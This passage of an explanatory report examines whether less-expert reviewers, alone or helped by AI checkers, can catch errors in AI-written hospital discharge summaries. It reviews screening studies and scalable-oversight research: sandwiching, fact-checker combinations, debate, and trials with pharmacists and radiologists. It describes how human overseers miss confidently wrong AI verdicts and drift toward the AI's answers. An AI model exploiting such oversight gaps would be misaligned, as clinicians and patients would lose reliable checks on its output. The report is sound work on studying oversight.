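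| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words, all notes | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors, all 217 notes | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Clinically significant errors, 75 discharge summaries | 248 | 13 | 6 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91% across all the notes and by 95% in the discharge summaries. The physicians then removed about half of those remaining. These are net figures, since either reviewer could have introduced new errors while editing. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers counted the errors before and after each review.

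Clinically significant errors made up 5.7% of all errors in the drafts and 8.9% of those left after the transcriptionists had finished, so the transcriptionists were slightly better at fixing ordinary English mistakes than errors with clinical consequences. In one note, the physician dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", leaving a normal-sounding instruction to give the opioid regularly, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored the missing words.

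Physicians added information to 59 of the notes before signing and deleted some from 37. A transcriptionist couldn't have done this, because making a note match the recording doesn't require knowing what was missing from the recording, which only the physician knows. If a physician misspoke and dictated 50 mg instead of 5 mg, a perfect transcription would contain the wrong dose, and Zhou and colleagues would generally have counted it as correct.

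These results probably overstate what a similar reviewer could do with an AI summary. Speech-recognition errors are often obvious nonsense, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy", while language models write fluently even when they are wrong. The recordings also averaged just under six minutes and followed the same order as the note. Someone checking Mrs Hale's summary would have to search eight days of notes, charts and results.

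### Comparison and judgement

A comparison task can be settled from the documents, so two careful people who read the same sources and know the rule should reach the same answer. A judgement task also requires the reviewer to weigh what the sources mean. Most of the successes here involved comparing a prescription with a filled order, a note with a recording, or a patient's account with pill bottles and pharmacy records. The negligence question in the Harvard study required judgement, and trained physicians often answered it differently from one another.

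One drug can raise both kinds of question. Mrs Hale's draft says that she starts apixaban at 5 mg twice a day, and anyone can compare that with the discharge order. A trained technician could also check whether the dose suits her, without needing a pharmacist, because experts have already turned that judgement into a rule. Under the American label for apixaban, the dose for patients with atrial fibrillation should be halved if at least two of three things are true: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. The technician would look up her age, weight and blood result and apply the rule.

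There is no such rule for deciding whether a 78-year-old who lives alone and walks unsteadily should take a blood thinner at all. Her physician has to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding after a fall, and ask what she wants. A technician could confirm that the summary reports the decision correctly, but not that the decision was a good one.

Written criteria are most useful when they leave little to interpret. In the Swedish study, an unplanned transfer to intensive care appeared five times in the records and was linked to an adverse event in four of them. A catch-all criterion, "any other undesirable outcome", appeared 87 times but was linked to only eight adverse events. A hospital might still keep a catch-all, since those eight could include harm that nobody had thought to list, but it would get many false alarms.

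Training also helps, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors. The technicians at Cedars-Sinai generally had 8 to 16 hours of teaching, watched at least five histories and took at least five under supervision, continuing until an expert judged them competent. In *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool*, two nurses practised on 15 charts and discussed five of them with a physician. They then agreed almost perfectly with the physician on the number of adverse events (kappa 0.98), well above the 0.40 to 0.60 in North Carolina. But physicians using this tool normally start from the nurses' findings, so the close agreement may partly mean that the physician accepted those findings.

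Successful delegation also tends to involve an expert who handles doubtful cases, but the expert has to respond. Transcriptionists marked words they couldn't make out with question marks so the physician could fill them in. Physicians signed 16 of the 217 notes with question marks still in them, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant.

Clear criteria, a source, training and an expert aren't always enough. The Global Trigger Tool teams in North Carolina had a list of triggers, the patient's record and a physician to make the final decision, and they missed at least half of the events. This may be partly because a trigger only marks where the nurse should look. She then has 20 minutes to judge whether harm occurred and whether care caused it. No study here changed one of these conditions while keeping the others the same, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

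Delegating the checking of AI summaries is most likely to fail with omissions. Every word that a physician dictates should appear in the note, so a transcriptionist can treat a missing word as a mismatch. But a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record. If it doesn't mention that a patient had a headache on her second day in the hospital, a less-expert reviewer can see the omission but may not know whether it matters.

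### Errors that never reach the expert

These methods share the weakness of staged review described earlier, which is that an error the first reviewer misses never reaches the physician. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guideline for reporting such studies, quotes a typical procedure for the Global Trigger Tool in which the review of a record ends if the nurses find no trigger.

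Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts, of which 200 contain a serious error. The first reviewer catches 90% of the flawed drafts, about the same rate as the Harvard screeners, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for the physician | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The physician reads 260 drafts instead of 1,000, but even a physician who never makes a mistake can't catch the 20 errors among the other 740.

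The hospital can estimate the number of missed errors by giving the physician a random sample of unflagged drafts. If the physician reads 74 of them, or one in ten, and finds two serious errors, the hospital would estimate that all 740 contain about 20. It can then work out the first reviewer's sensitivity:

Sensitivity = errors in flagged drafts ÷ (errors in flagged drafts + estimated errors in unflagged drafts)

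With these numbers, that is 180 ÷ (180 + 20), or 90%. Ideally, the physician would read the sample mixed in with the flagged drafts without knowing which are which, because the unflagged ones may otherwise get less attention.

A sample this small gives only a very rough estimate of the first reviewer's sensitivity. There is about a 12% chance that it would contain none of the 20 errors, in which case the hospital might conclude that the reviewer had missed nothing. Even after a clean sample, the unflagged drafts could plausibly contain nearly 30 serious errors, which would put the sensitivity at about 86%. Sampling also corrects very little, since a one-in-ten sample catches only two of the 20 errors on average. It is mainly useful for checking whether the first stage is good enough to keep.

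The Swedish study shows how much a sample can miss. Physicians on each team read every tenth record that their nurse hadn't flagged, only about 20 records each, and noted anything extra they found in the flagged ones. These checks found nine more events for the Global Trigger Tool team. Comparing that team's findings with the other team's then added another 43, although the physicians may have seen and rejected some of those at the second stage.

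Few hospitals or researchers properly measure how many errors screening misses, because it means reading a lot of records in which nothing is wrong. Nebeker, Stoddard and Rosen explain in *Considering Sensitivity and Positive Predictive Value* that studies usually report a trigger's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. Researchers can estimate this from a small sample of flagged cases. It shows how much of the physician's time goes on false alarms, but not how many errors nobody flagged. Another common check, having a second nurse screen 10% of the records, measures only whether the nurses agree.

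A hospital can also require more checking before a reviewer passes a record. In the Dutch project, nurses read the nursing record first and sent the case on if they found a criterion. If they found none, they had to read the medical record as well before they could close the case. For an AI summary, a less-expert reviewer might do a quick comparison first, then work through the orders and results for any draft that seemed to have no errors. That would take longer, but the extra time would go to the drafts that no physician was going to check.

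Screening also saves less time when errors are common. Only 3.7% of the New York admissions involved an adverse event, so most records could stop at the first stage. The older AI narratives from San Francisco averaged nearly three errors each, and a reviewer who flagged every draft with any error would have sent almost all of them to the physician. A hospital could ask reviewers to flag single statements instead of whole drafts, or to flag only errors that could cause harm. The second option saves the physician more time, but the less-expert reviewer must then judge which errors are harmful.

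## What have sandwiching experiments found?

In sandwiching experiments, AI help has usually made non-experts more accurate than they were alone, but it has less often made them more accurate than the AI alone. A hospital needs both comparisons, because a less-expert reviewer may not be worth adding if the reviewer and an AI checker together find fewer errors than the checker alone.

### Cotra's proposal

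Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of text about illness, so it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text plausibly, so by default it might imitate an ill-informed stranger instead. Someone with no medical training couldn't easily tell which kind of answer they were reading.

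Cotra proposed choosing tasks where the model is more capable than the non-experts who work with it but less capable than the experts who score the results at the end. Cotra agreed, in reply to a comment on the essay, that the model should not be trained on any data from the experts. The experiment is practice for a time when AI systems outperform every expert, and a method that needed expert help along the way would be no use then.

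In a hospital version, a documentation specialist might use an AI checker to judge statement 2 in Mrs Hale's draft, that atrial fibrillation set off her heart failure. A cardiologist who hadn't helped set up the checker or answered any questions would later decide whether that judgement was right. The hospital's problem is easier than the one Cotra had in mind, because it employs cardiologists and only wants to avoid having them read every draft. It can use the experiment to find out which kinds of error it would miss without them.

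One commenter on the essay pointed out that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Together they tend to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer, because neither knows everything the other would need to hear. A less-expert reviewer who doesn't know what to ask an AI checker could have the same difficulty.

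### The first experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of the proposal at the AI company Anthropic. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read, a time limit that made them non-experts.

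Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 alone. They could ask the model anything and restart the conversation if they thought it was repeating an earlier mistake.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
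| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tasks. They reported several ways of catching its mistakes. On the exam questions, they asked the model about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked it for a quotation and searched for it in the text. They found the model more useful for facts than for interpretation. Less-expert reviewers without AI also tend to do best on facts.

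The experiment was very small, with five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues left one person out of each group because that person did far better alone than the others (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). This kept the groups non-expert but also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which hospital reviewers rarely would. No experts took part, and the 90.0% for exam questions is a guess at how a committee of experts would score.

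Participants also became overconfident. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. The researchers combined the four participants' answers into a group answer, weighted by confidence. On the 84 questions where the group answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. A hospital that let reviewers skip the specialist whenever they felt certain would therefore let some errors through.

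### Non-experts who followed the AI

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know much about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one per topic. For each question, they gave an initial answer, chatted with a GPT-3.5 model and answered again, which took a median of about seven minutes. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly.

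Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. Copying the model's direct answers would have resulted in 75% accuracy, and the difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant.

By a rough count from the published figures, participants lost more correct answers than they gained by using their own judgement. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, making 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. The model had answered the other 576 questions correctly, but participants' overall accuracy of 71% means that they got about 100 of them wrong.

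The researchers read the conversations behind the 72 rescued answers. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So questioning a model can work, but it would be much less effective against a model whose errors are consistent.

Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. However, these participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so another study would need to confirm it. If the result holds, arguments on both sides would be most useful to a hospital for the kinds of statement its AI checker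 often misjudges.

In the second study, people had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one. Participants first saw GPT-4's written answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

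The lists didn't help. Participants who had them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for participants without them. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert's research.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for the most correct answers didn't prevent this. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, could have had a similar effect.

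A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one a reviewer confirms may make the conclusion seem safer. Suppose an AI checker approves a full dose of apixaban for Mrs Hale, whose creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. It explains that she is under 80 and weighs 64 kg, so she meets only one of the three criteria for halving the dose, and two are required. A technician finds her age, her creatinine and the weight of 64 kg in the record. But 64 kg was her weight on admission. She has since lost 6 kg of fluid, and at 58 kg she meets a second criterion and should go home on half the dose. A technician who had worked through the rule before reading the explanation would have been more likely to look for her latest weight.

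Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. This group was small, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Still, the results suggest that seeing an AI answer can bring everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's, which would make a hospital's weakest reviewers more accurate and its best reviewers less so.

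### What people already knew

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined Anthropic's earlier data to see why participants had beaten the model. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. A second dataset showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had produced the gain, longer conversations should arguably have led to the right answer more often.

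They suggest a simpler explanation, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. To see how well this could work, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the others, while the model is right on 60% of the questions the person knows and 60% of those they don't.

- Alone, the person scores 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55%.
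- The model alone scores 60%.
- If the person answers what they know and copies the model on the rest, the score is 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76%.

These results are close to the real ones, though the person in the example never checks anything the model says.

The message counts are only indirect evidence. Hard questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the questioning helps. The pattern also didn't appear on the story questions, where people gained more from the model. So participants' own knowledge probably explains some of the gain on the exam questions, but how much is unknown.

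Recchia and colleagues cite a broader review with similar results, published in 2024 by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This suggests that AI should help different hospital reviewers in different ways. A nurse who saw Mrs Hale confused after dark knows something the AI checker can't find in the record. She can correct the draft on that point and rely on the checker for the contents of a scan report she has never opened. Better models will keep reducing the advantage people had on exam questions, but they won't reduce the nurse's advantage, which comes from having seen the patient.

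A documentation specialist works from the same record as the checker and usually has less medical knowledge. On questions of interpretation, the specialist is in much the same position as someone judging a Lojban sentence and would probably follow the checker most of the time. The specialist may still have information about the hospital that the checker lacks, such as which template always fills in the wrong date. These predictions come from experiments on quiz questions, and the clinical studies of assisted reviewers are a better test of them.

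### Evidence without a verdict

The strongest results in favour of assisted non-experts come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, then scored their answers against labels from more careful human raters.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for groups of people who voted on each sentence.

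The researchers then combined the fact-checker with people, using the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and people's verdicts on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. The combination was right 89.3% of the time overall. This rose to 91.3% when people could also see the fact-checker's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict.

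What people saw made a large difference. In one round, the researchers gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences:

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% accurate | 61.5% accurate |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% accurate | 64.0% accurate |
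| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% accurate | Significantly less accurate than with no help |

Only the combination of search results and quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right without misleading them when it was wrong. People who saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts did about as well as people with no help, possibly because they ignored both. For Mrs Hale's apixaban, the first finding would favour a checker that displayed her age, creatinine and every recorded weight with its date, and left the reviewer to apply the rule.

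In a later round, after the same pool of people had practised, their unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. A hospital might therefore get more from evidence displays while reviewers are new, and should test the displays again once the reviewers have experience.

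Practice may also account for some of the rise from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3% in a later one, which was open to people who had taken part before. The comparison in the table is fairer because those groups worked at about the same time. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the combined results are probably slightly better than they would be on new sentences.

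When only doubtful cases go to people, as in any staged review, nobody sees the mistakes made confidently at the first stage. The published figures imply that the fact-checker made about 125 such mistakes, roughly three quarters of the errors left in the best combination. In a hospital using this method, no person would check a confidently wrong verdict on a sentence about a blood thinner.

### Debates

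Another way to help a non-expert is to have two AI systems argue for different answers while the person acts as judge. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge won't have to find them alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, which was a statistically significant gain. Judges who heard a single expert argue for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve, which makes the difference of about nine points between the groups afterward a safer guide to the effect of debate than the 16-point gain. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

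Other findings are less encouraging. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read a debate about who was the culprit in a story and decided which side to believe. It concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues on four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best when the ability gap between the two sides was held constant, but the success rate of every method fell as the system under review became stronger. Results from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

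A debate about a clinical summary would also cover only the issues that the AI systems raised. Two systems could argue about whether Mrs Hale's heart failure came from atrial fibrillation, but the missing advice about weighing herself would come up only if one of them noticed the omission.

### A test with clinical summaries

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production, so hospitals can't adopt a method that those companies have already proved in practice. A hospital or research group could, however, run its own sandwiching experiment using real AI drafts from past hospital stays.

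First, a panel of specialists would read each draft with the full record and list its errors and omissions, and this list would be the reference standard. For a discharge summary, the panel would probably need physicians, a pharmacist and a nurse. The researchers could also plant some errors so that they knew a few answers for certain, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

The drafts would then go through four kinds of check, or arms:

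| Arm | Who or what checks the draft | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | A less-expert reviewer with the draft and the record | Gives the starting point |
| AI checker alone | Software, with nobody editing its findings | Shows whether the reviewer adds anything |
| Reviewer with AI | A less-expert reviewer who can use the checker | Tests the proposed way of working |
| Specialist | A specialist who isn't on the panel | Shows what the hospital would give up |

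None of the experiments described so far measured all four. Anthropic's researchers used published estimates for experts, and the other studies didn't test specialists under the same conditions.

Each reviewer should check some drafts alone and others with the AI checker, but never the same draft twice, since they might remember the errors. They shouldn't see the right answers until the end. The panel shouldn't help write the checker's instructions, and the panel's list of errors shouldn't be used to train it. Otherwise the hospital would be testing how well the checker copies its specialists on drafts they have already judged.

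The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as errors found, because a reviewer who marked every sentence would catch every inaccuracy. They should also report omissions separately, since an AI checker may compare doses well but overlook missing information.

This test would suit documentation staff and pharmacy technicians better than nurses, because drafts from past stays can't show how much a nurse's first-hand knowledge adds.

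### Specialists who disagree

Specialist panels don't always agree on what counts as an error. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) asked 31 clinicians in and around Ghent, Belgium, all but two of them physicians, to judge the same 30 AI summaries. The source letters came from real patient records, which the researchers had altered to protect privacy.

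The 31 clinicians answered 61 questions about each summary's layout and 33 about its content, such as whether the admission date was correct. On a typical layout question, 97% of them gave the same answer, compared with 84% on a typical content question and 69% on a typical question about medications. Across all the questions, the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, well below the 0.61 that physicians in the Harvard study reached on adverse events.

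Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the task. The model's instructions were to "show temporary medication", which clinicians interpreted in different ways. In one summary, the model described vitamin D as unchanged because it was on the admission list, although it wasn't on the discharge list. Clinicians disagreed about whether this was a hallucination.

A larger panel would reduce careless mistakes. If three specialists each judged a statement correctly 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But adding votes can't settle a question that the specialists understand differently, so the panel should agree on rules and try them on practice drafts first.

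The researchers could then score reviewers mainly on the errors that the whole panel accepted and report the disputed ones separately. The specialist arm would help set a realistic standard for the other reviewers. If a cardiologist outside the panel found only 80% of the errors on the panel's list, it would be unfair to expect a documentation specialist to find them all.

### The share of the gap recovered

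With the results of all four arms, a hospital can calculate how much of the distance between the less-expert reviewer and the specialist the AI help has closed:

Share of the gap recovered = (reviewer with AI − reviewer alone) ÷ (specialist − reviewer alone)

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the errors alone and 62% with AI help, while specialists find 80%. The AI help has closed 12 percentage points of the 30-point gap, or 40% of it.

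Whether this is a good return also depends on how well the AI checker does alone. If it finds 65% of the errors without a reviewer, it recovers 15 of the 30 points, or 50%, and adding the reviewer has lowered the share of errors found by three points. The reviewer must have dismissed some of the checker's correct findings, and any extra errors the reviewer spotted weren't enough to make up for them.

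The same calculation gives a rough comparison of the main experiments. The studies by Recchia et al. and Jain et al. didn't measure experts' accuracy, so the table uses an assumed expert score of 100% for them.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People and AI | Experts | Recovered by people and AI | Recovered by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% | 55% | 26% |
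| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% | 63% | 41% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% | 100% | 36% | 44% |
| Jain and colleagues, with quotations | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 55% | 37% |

The tasks differ and the experts' scores are estimates or assumptions, so the percentages in the last two columns aren't precise enough to rank the methods. It is more useful to compare the two columns within each row. People added something in three of the four rows. The exception was the row in which they knew little about the subject and could see the AI's answer.

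The share of the gap recovered can also be misleading when the gap is small. If specialists found 54% of the errors and reviewers alone found 50%, a two-point gain would close half the gap, but the reviewers would still miss 48% of the errors. A hospital should always also report the four original percentages.

The test would need many errors to produce a clear result. With 200 errors, a result of 62% could easily be seven points too high or too low, so a three-point difference from the AI checker might be due to chance. A hospital that wanted separate results for medication errors and omissions would need about 200 of each.

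A reviewer may be worth having even if they lower the share of errors found. Suppose the drafts contain 100 errors. The checker alone finds 65 and raises 60 false alarms, while the reviewer with AI finds 62 and raises 15. A physician would then have 77 findings to consider instead of 125, but three more errors would be missed. Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on how serious those three errors are.

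The hospital could also have the reviewer check the draft first, without seeing the checker's findings, and keep everything that either of them marked. The reviewer could then no longer cancel a correct finding, which is how the 65% became 62%. Together they would miss only the errors that both had missed. If their mistakes were independent, that would be 50% × 35%, or 17.5%, so they would find 82.5% of the errors, slightly more than the specialist. The real figure would probably be lower, because a subtle error is likely to escape both. The physician would also have to sort through two sets of false alarms.

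## Does AI help clinicians check content outside their expertise?

AI help may let clinicians catch more errors in content from other specialties, but the most relevant trial was too small to confirm this, and its participants did worse on drug doses when they had AI help. None of the clinical studies closest to a sandwiching experiment had nurses, pharmacy technicians or documentation staff use AI to check a specialist's summary, and each lacked at least one of the four arms that a full test needs (reviewer alone, AI alone, reviewer with AI, and specialist).

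### Pharmacists and sixteen specialties

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six hospital pharmacists in Singapore fictional cases from 16 specialties, including cardiology, oncology and ophthalmology. Each case had a clinical note and a list of prescriptions. The 40 cases contained 91 prescribing errors, which the researchers adapted from their hospital's reports.

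Each pharmacist checked seven or eight cases alone. At least a day before or after, they checked seven or eight different cases with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They had 90 minutes for each set, or about 12 minutes per case.

A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians decided what the errors were and how much harm each could do. To count as correct, an answer had to identify the drug and the problem, propose an acceptable solution and pose no significant risk to the patient. Meeting this standard is harder than marking a prescription as doubtful, which might be all a first reviewer in a hospital has to do.

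| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors correctly identified | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Share of reported problems that were real | 52% | 35% | 57% |

The pharmacists seem to have improved on the model's results. Alone, the model raised nearly two false alarms for every real problem. Using its output, the pharmacists found more errors than the model did, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real. If matching the panel's answers counts as closing 100% of the gap, the pharmacists with the model closed 28% and the model alone closed 9%.

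All of these results could be due to chance. The differences in overall accuracy between the three ways of working weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38), meaning that differences at least this large would turn up 38% of the time even if all three were equally good. Only 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, so the rise from 52% to 66% amounts to about four errors. But the test seems to have treated each pharmacist's two sets of results as if they came from different people, which can hide a real improvement.

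The study had no specialist arm. The panel only set the reference standard, and nobody asked a cardiologist to check the cardiology cases under the same time limit.

The pharmacists were less accurate with the model's help on one of the most common kinds of error, an unsuitable dose, frequency or length of treatment. They correctly identified 52% of these errors when working alone and 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model had learned from general text instead of the latest local guidelines. The pharmacists could look up their hospital's guidelines in both rounds, so they had a way to find the right dose when the model's advice was wrong.

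This result matters because specialist content has many local rules and exceptions. Under the American label, for example, Mrs Hale's apixaban dose depends on her age, weight and creatinine. European prescribing information adds that a patient with severely reduced kidney function should take the lower dose even if she meets none of those three criteria. An AI checker that applied the American rule in a European hospital could approve twice the correct dose, and its explanation would describe the American rule accurately. Reviewers with the least expertise most need the checker's help but are least able to tell when it is wrong. A pharmacist might notice this error, but a documentation specialist would probably have no reason to doubt the explanation.

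The drop of nine percentage points is still weak evidence by itself. The pharmacists saw different cases with and without help, and the dosing errors in the assisted cases may have been harder. Giving the model the right documents may not be an easy fix. In the same study, Claude was right on 49% of the errors when it could search the hospital's drug guidelines, compared with 51% when it could not.

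The earlier calculation of how many errors get through assumed that a pharmacist finds 90% of medication errors. Working unassisted, these pharmacists found about half of that. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these pharmacists were judging whether treatment suited the patient, while much of medication reconciliation involves comparing lists. But a hospital that expects its pharmacists to catch unsuitable prescriptions as well as mismatched ones should plan for a much lower rate than 90%.

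Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals with too few pharmacists could have the model screen prescriptions first and send only the doubtful ones to a pharmacist. By their figures, the model would miss 48% of the serious errors in that first screening.

### Readers with different training

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much specialist training matters when readers have no AI help. The researchers gave eight readers 200 reports, half of them free of errors. The other 100 contained 120 errors that radiologists had made in routine work, such as a missing word, a contradiction or the wrong side of the body. The table gives the average for each pair of readers and the results of DeepSeek-R1, the best of the language models tested.

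| Reader | All errors found | Wrong locations found | Errors of meaning found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 93% | 74% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 88% | 83% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 88% | 59% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 48% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 97% | 93% | 3% |

Seniority made little difference among the radiologists, but training in radiology mattered more, depending on the kind of error. The non-radiologists found wrong locations as often as the junior radiologists, probably because these errors make a report contradict itself, for example by mentioning the left kidney in one place and the right in another. They did much worse than the junior radiologists on errors of meaning. Non-physicians missed most errors of every kind except a small "other" category, and found only 20% of omissions.

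Zhou and colleagues left out reports that needed another look at the scan, so a reader could find the errors in the text, and the test was closer to proofreading than to checking a diagnosis. The model's score may also be inflated. To build the reference standard, a junior radiologist marked errors and language models, including DeepSeek-R1, suggested others. A senior radiologist made the final decision, but errors that DeepSeek-R1 tended to notice were still more likely to be included.

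The study did not test readers using the model, which is the test that matters most here. If the non-physicians had copied DeepSeek-R1's findings, they would have gone from 38% to 83%, higher than the senior radiologists. But people in sandwiching experiments often reject some of an AI system's correct answers, and readers who raise many false alarms may not be good at recognising the model's false alarms.

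### Physicians who oversee an AI system

In a large Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compared an AI system with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical dialogue system that asks about symptoms but isn't supposed to give personal medical advice.

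Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For each scenario, they held three text conversations, one with g-AMIE, one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and one with an early-career primary care physician. After taking the history, g-AMIE or the clinician wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

An overseeing physician read the conversation and the note without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had taken the history. The overseer could edit anything, and either approved the message or asked for another consultation. Overseers had a median of 12 years' experience. Other physicians then rated the results.

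| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages that overseers approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the overseer's edits didn't improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

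This study reverses the roles in the question about less-expert reviewers. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants produced work for a physician to check and never checked the AI system's work, so the study can't show whether a nurse could verify a physician's reasoning with AI help. Vedadi and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison between the groups probably underestimates the clinicians, because clinicians don't normally work by text or withhold their advice.

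The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Some edits only shortened a wordy note, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have marked the note down for that. The raters judged the overseer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their objections were usually to how the overseer had edited the note. If experienced physicians can make a good draft worse, a hospital shouldn't assume that every change by a less-expert reviewer improves it.

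Oversight took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They saved that time because they didn't have to talk to the patient, so the result doesn't show how long it takes to check a summary of an eight-day stay.

### Residents editing AI drafts

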